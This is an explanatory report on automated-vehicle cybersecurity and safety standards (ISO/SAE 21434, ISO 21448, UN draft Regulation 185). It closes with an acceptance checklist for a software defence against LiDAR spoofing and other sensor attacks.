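ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to the standard. Under the standard, engineers identify what an attacker could harm, estimate how serious and feasible each attack is, set security goals and verify that the vehicle meets them. The standard does not prescribe a particular technology.

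ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun prevents a camera from detecting a lorry. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so the same failure to detect a pedestrian can fall under ISO 21448 if fog caused it and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker's laser did.

A software-only defence needs both a security analysis and a safety analysis. If it misclassifies wet asphalt as an attack and the car brakes, it creates a hazard without any attacker, so its false alarms should be analysed under ISO 21448. A security team that tests only attacks can easily overlook these false alarms.

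### New rules for automated driving

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, voted for rules on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

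The rules cover Level 3 and above (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), so they exclude driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments (including simulators), a data recorder and continuous monitoring of cars in use. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these measures and on a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) than on strict pass/fail tests. The results of all six tests of a software-only defence could serve as evidence in the safety case.

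An automated car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to explain how they make this comparison, but it allows several methods. The standard is hard to meet under LiDAR spoofing, because a human driver can't see an infrared laser phantom and wouldn't brake for it. The laser also wouldn't hide a pedestrian from a human driver.

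National rules differ. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. The United States takes part in a parallel global regulation, but each country would still have to work it into its own rules, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex.

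Guidance on testing can exclude older vehicles. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* covers verification of Level 3 and 4 systems and includes cybersecurity considerations, but it exempts systems that were already in use or development when it was published. An operator of older robotaxis could still follow it voluntarily.

### An acceptance checklist

Words such as "sufficient" and "competent" leave room for disagreement. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) stress that engineers, regulators and the public need a common understanding of safety and risk. A carmaker should therefore put its limits in writing before the tests begin. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to choose limits that the defence already meets.

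The maker or operator can accept the defence if it meets all of these conditions:

- The team has listed the phantoms, removal attacks, position errors and blinding attacks that each sensor might face. For each one, it has stated the distances and attacker abilities that the defence covers.
- On drives that nobody used for tuning, the number of false alarms per hour stays below the limit for each response. The limit for emergency braking is much stricter than the limit for gentle slowing.
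- At every distance at which the car might need to brake, the protected system misses no more real people and vehicles than the unprotected one, within the statistical margin set beforehand.
- For each listed attack, the upper bound on the success rate is below the limit, and not just the measured rate. This includes the best attack that the separate team found with full knowledge of the defence.
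- In the full driving loop, the defence reduces collisions and dangerous stops under attack without causing more of them in normal traffic.
- On the car's own computer, under full load, every scan meets the deadline. If a check runs out of time, the car has a safe response.
- The software in the car is exactly the version that passed. Tsai and colleagues check this with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if someone alters the file.
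- Someone is responsible for reviewing alarms from the fleet and repeating the relevant tests after a new detector, a firmware update or a newly published attack.

If the defence fails only in certain conditions, the maker can restrict where or how the car drives itself. This makes sense if:

- The car can recognise the condition before it becomes dangerous, or the operator can avoid it when planning routes. A ban on driving in fog achieves little if the software notices the fog too late.
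- The defence passes every test within the remaining conditions, including a speed limit that suits the distance over which the car can trust its data.
- The car remains useful. A shuttle may manage with a low speed limit, but a motorway lorry may not.

The maker should change the sensors, or withdraw the automated function, if:

- A dangerous scene and a harmless one can produce the same data in all the existing sensors, and an attacker could realistically cause this on the roads where the car has to drive.
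- Restrictions would leave the car with too little useful work, or nobody can enforce them.
- For a sensor change, the new sensor has passed the same tests in the car, including the one with an adaptive attacker. Until it is fitted, the affected function stays off or restricted.
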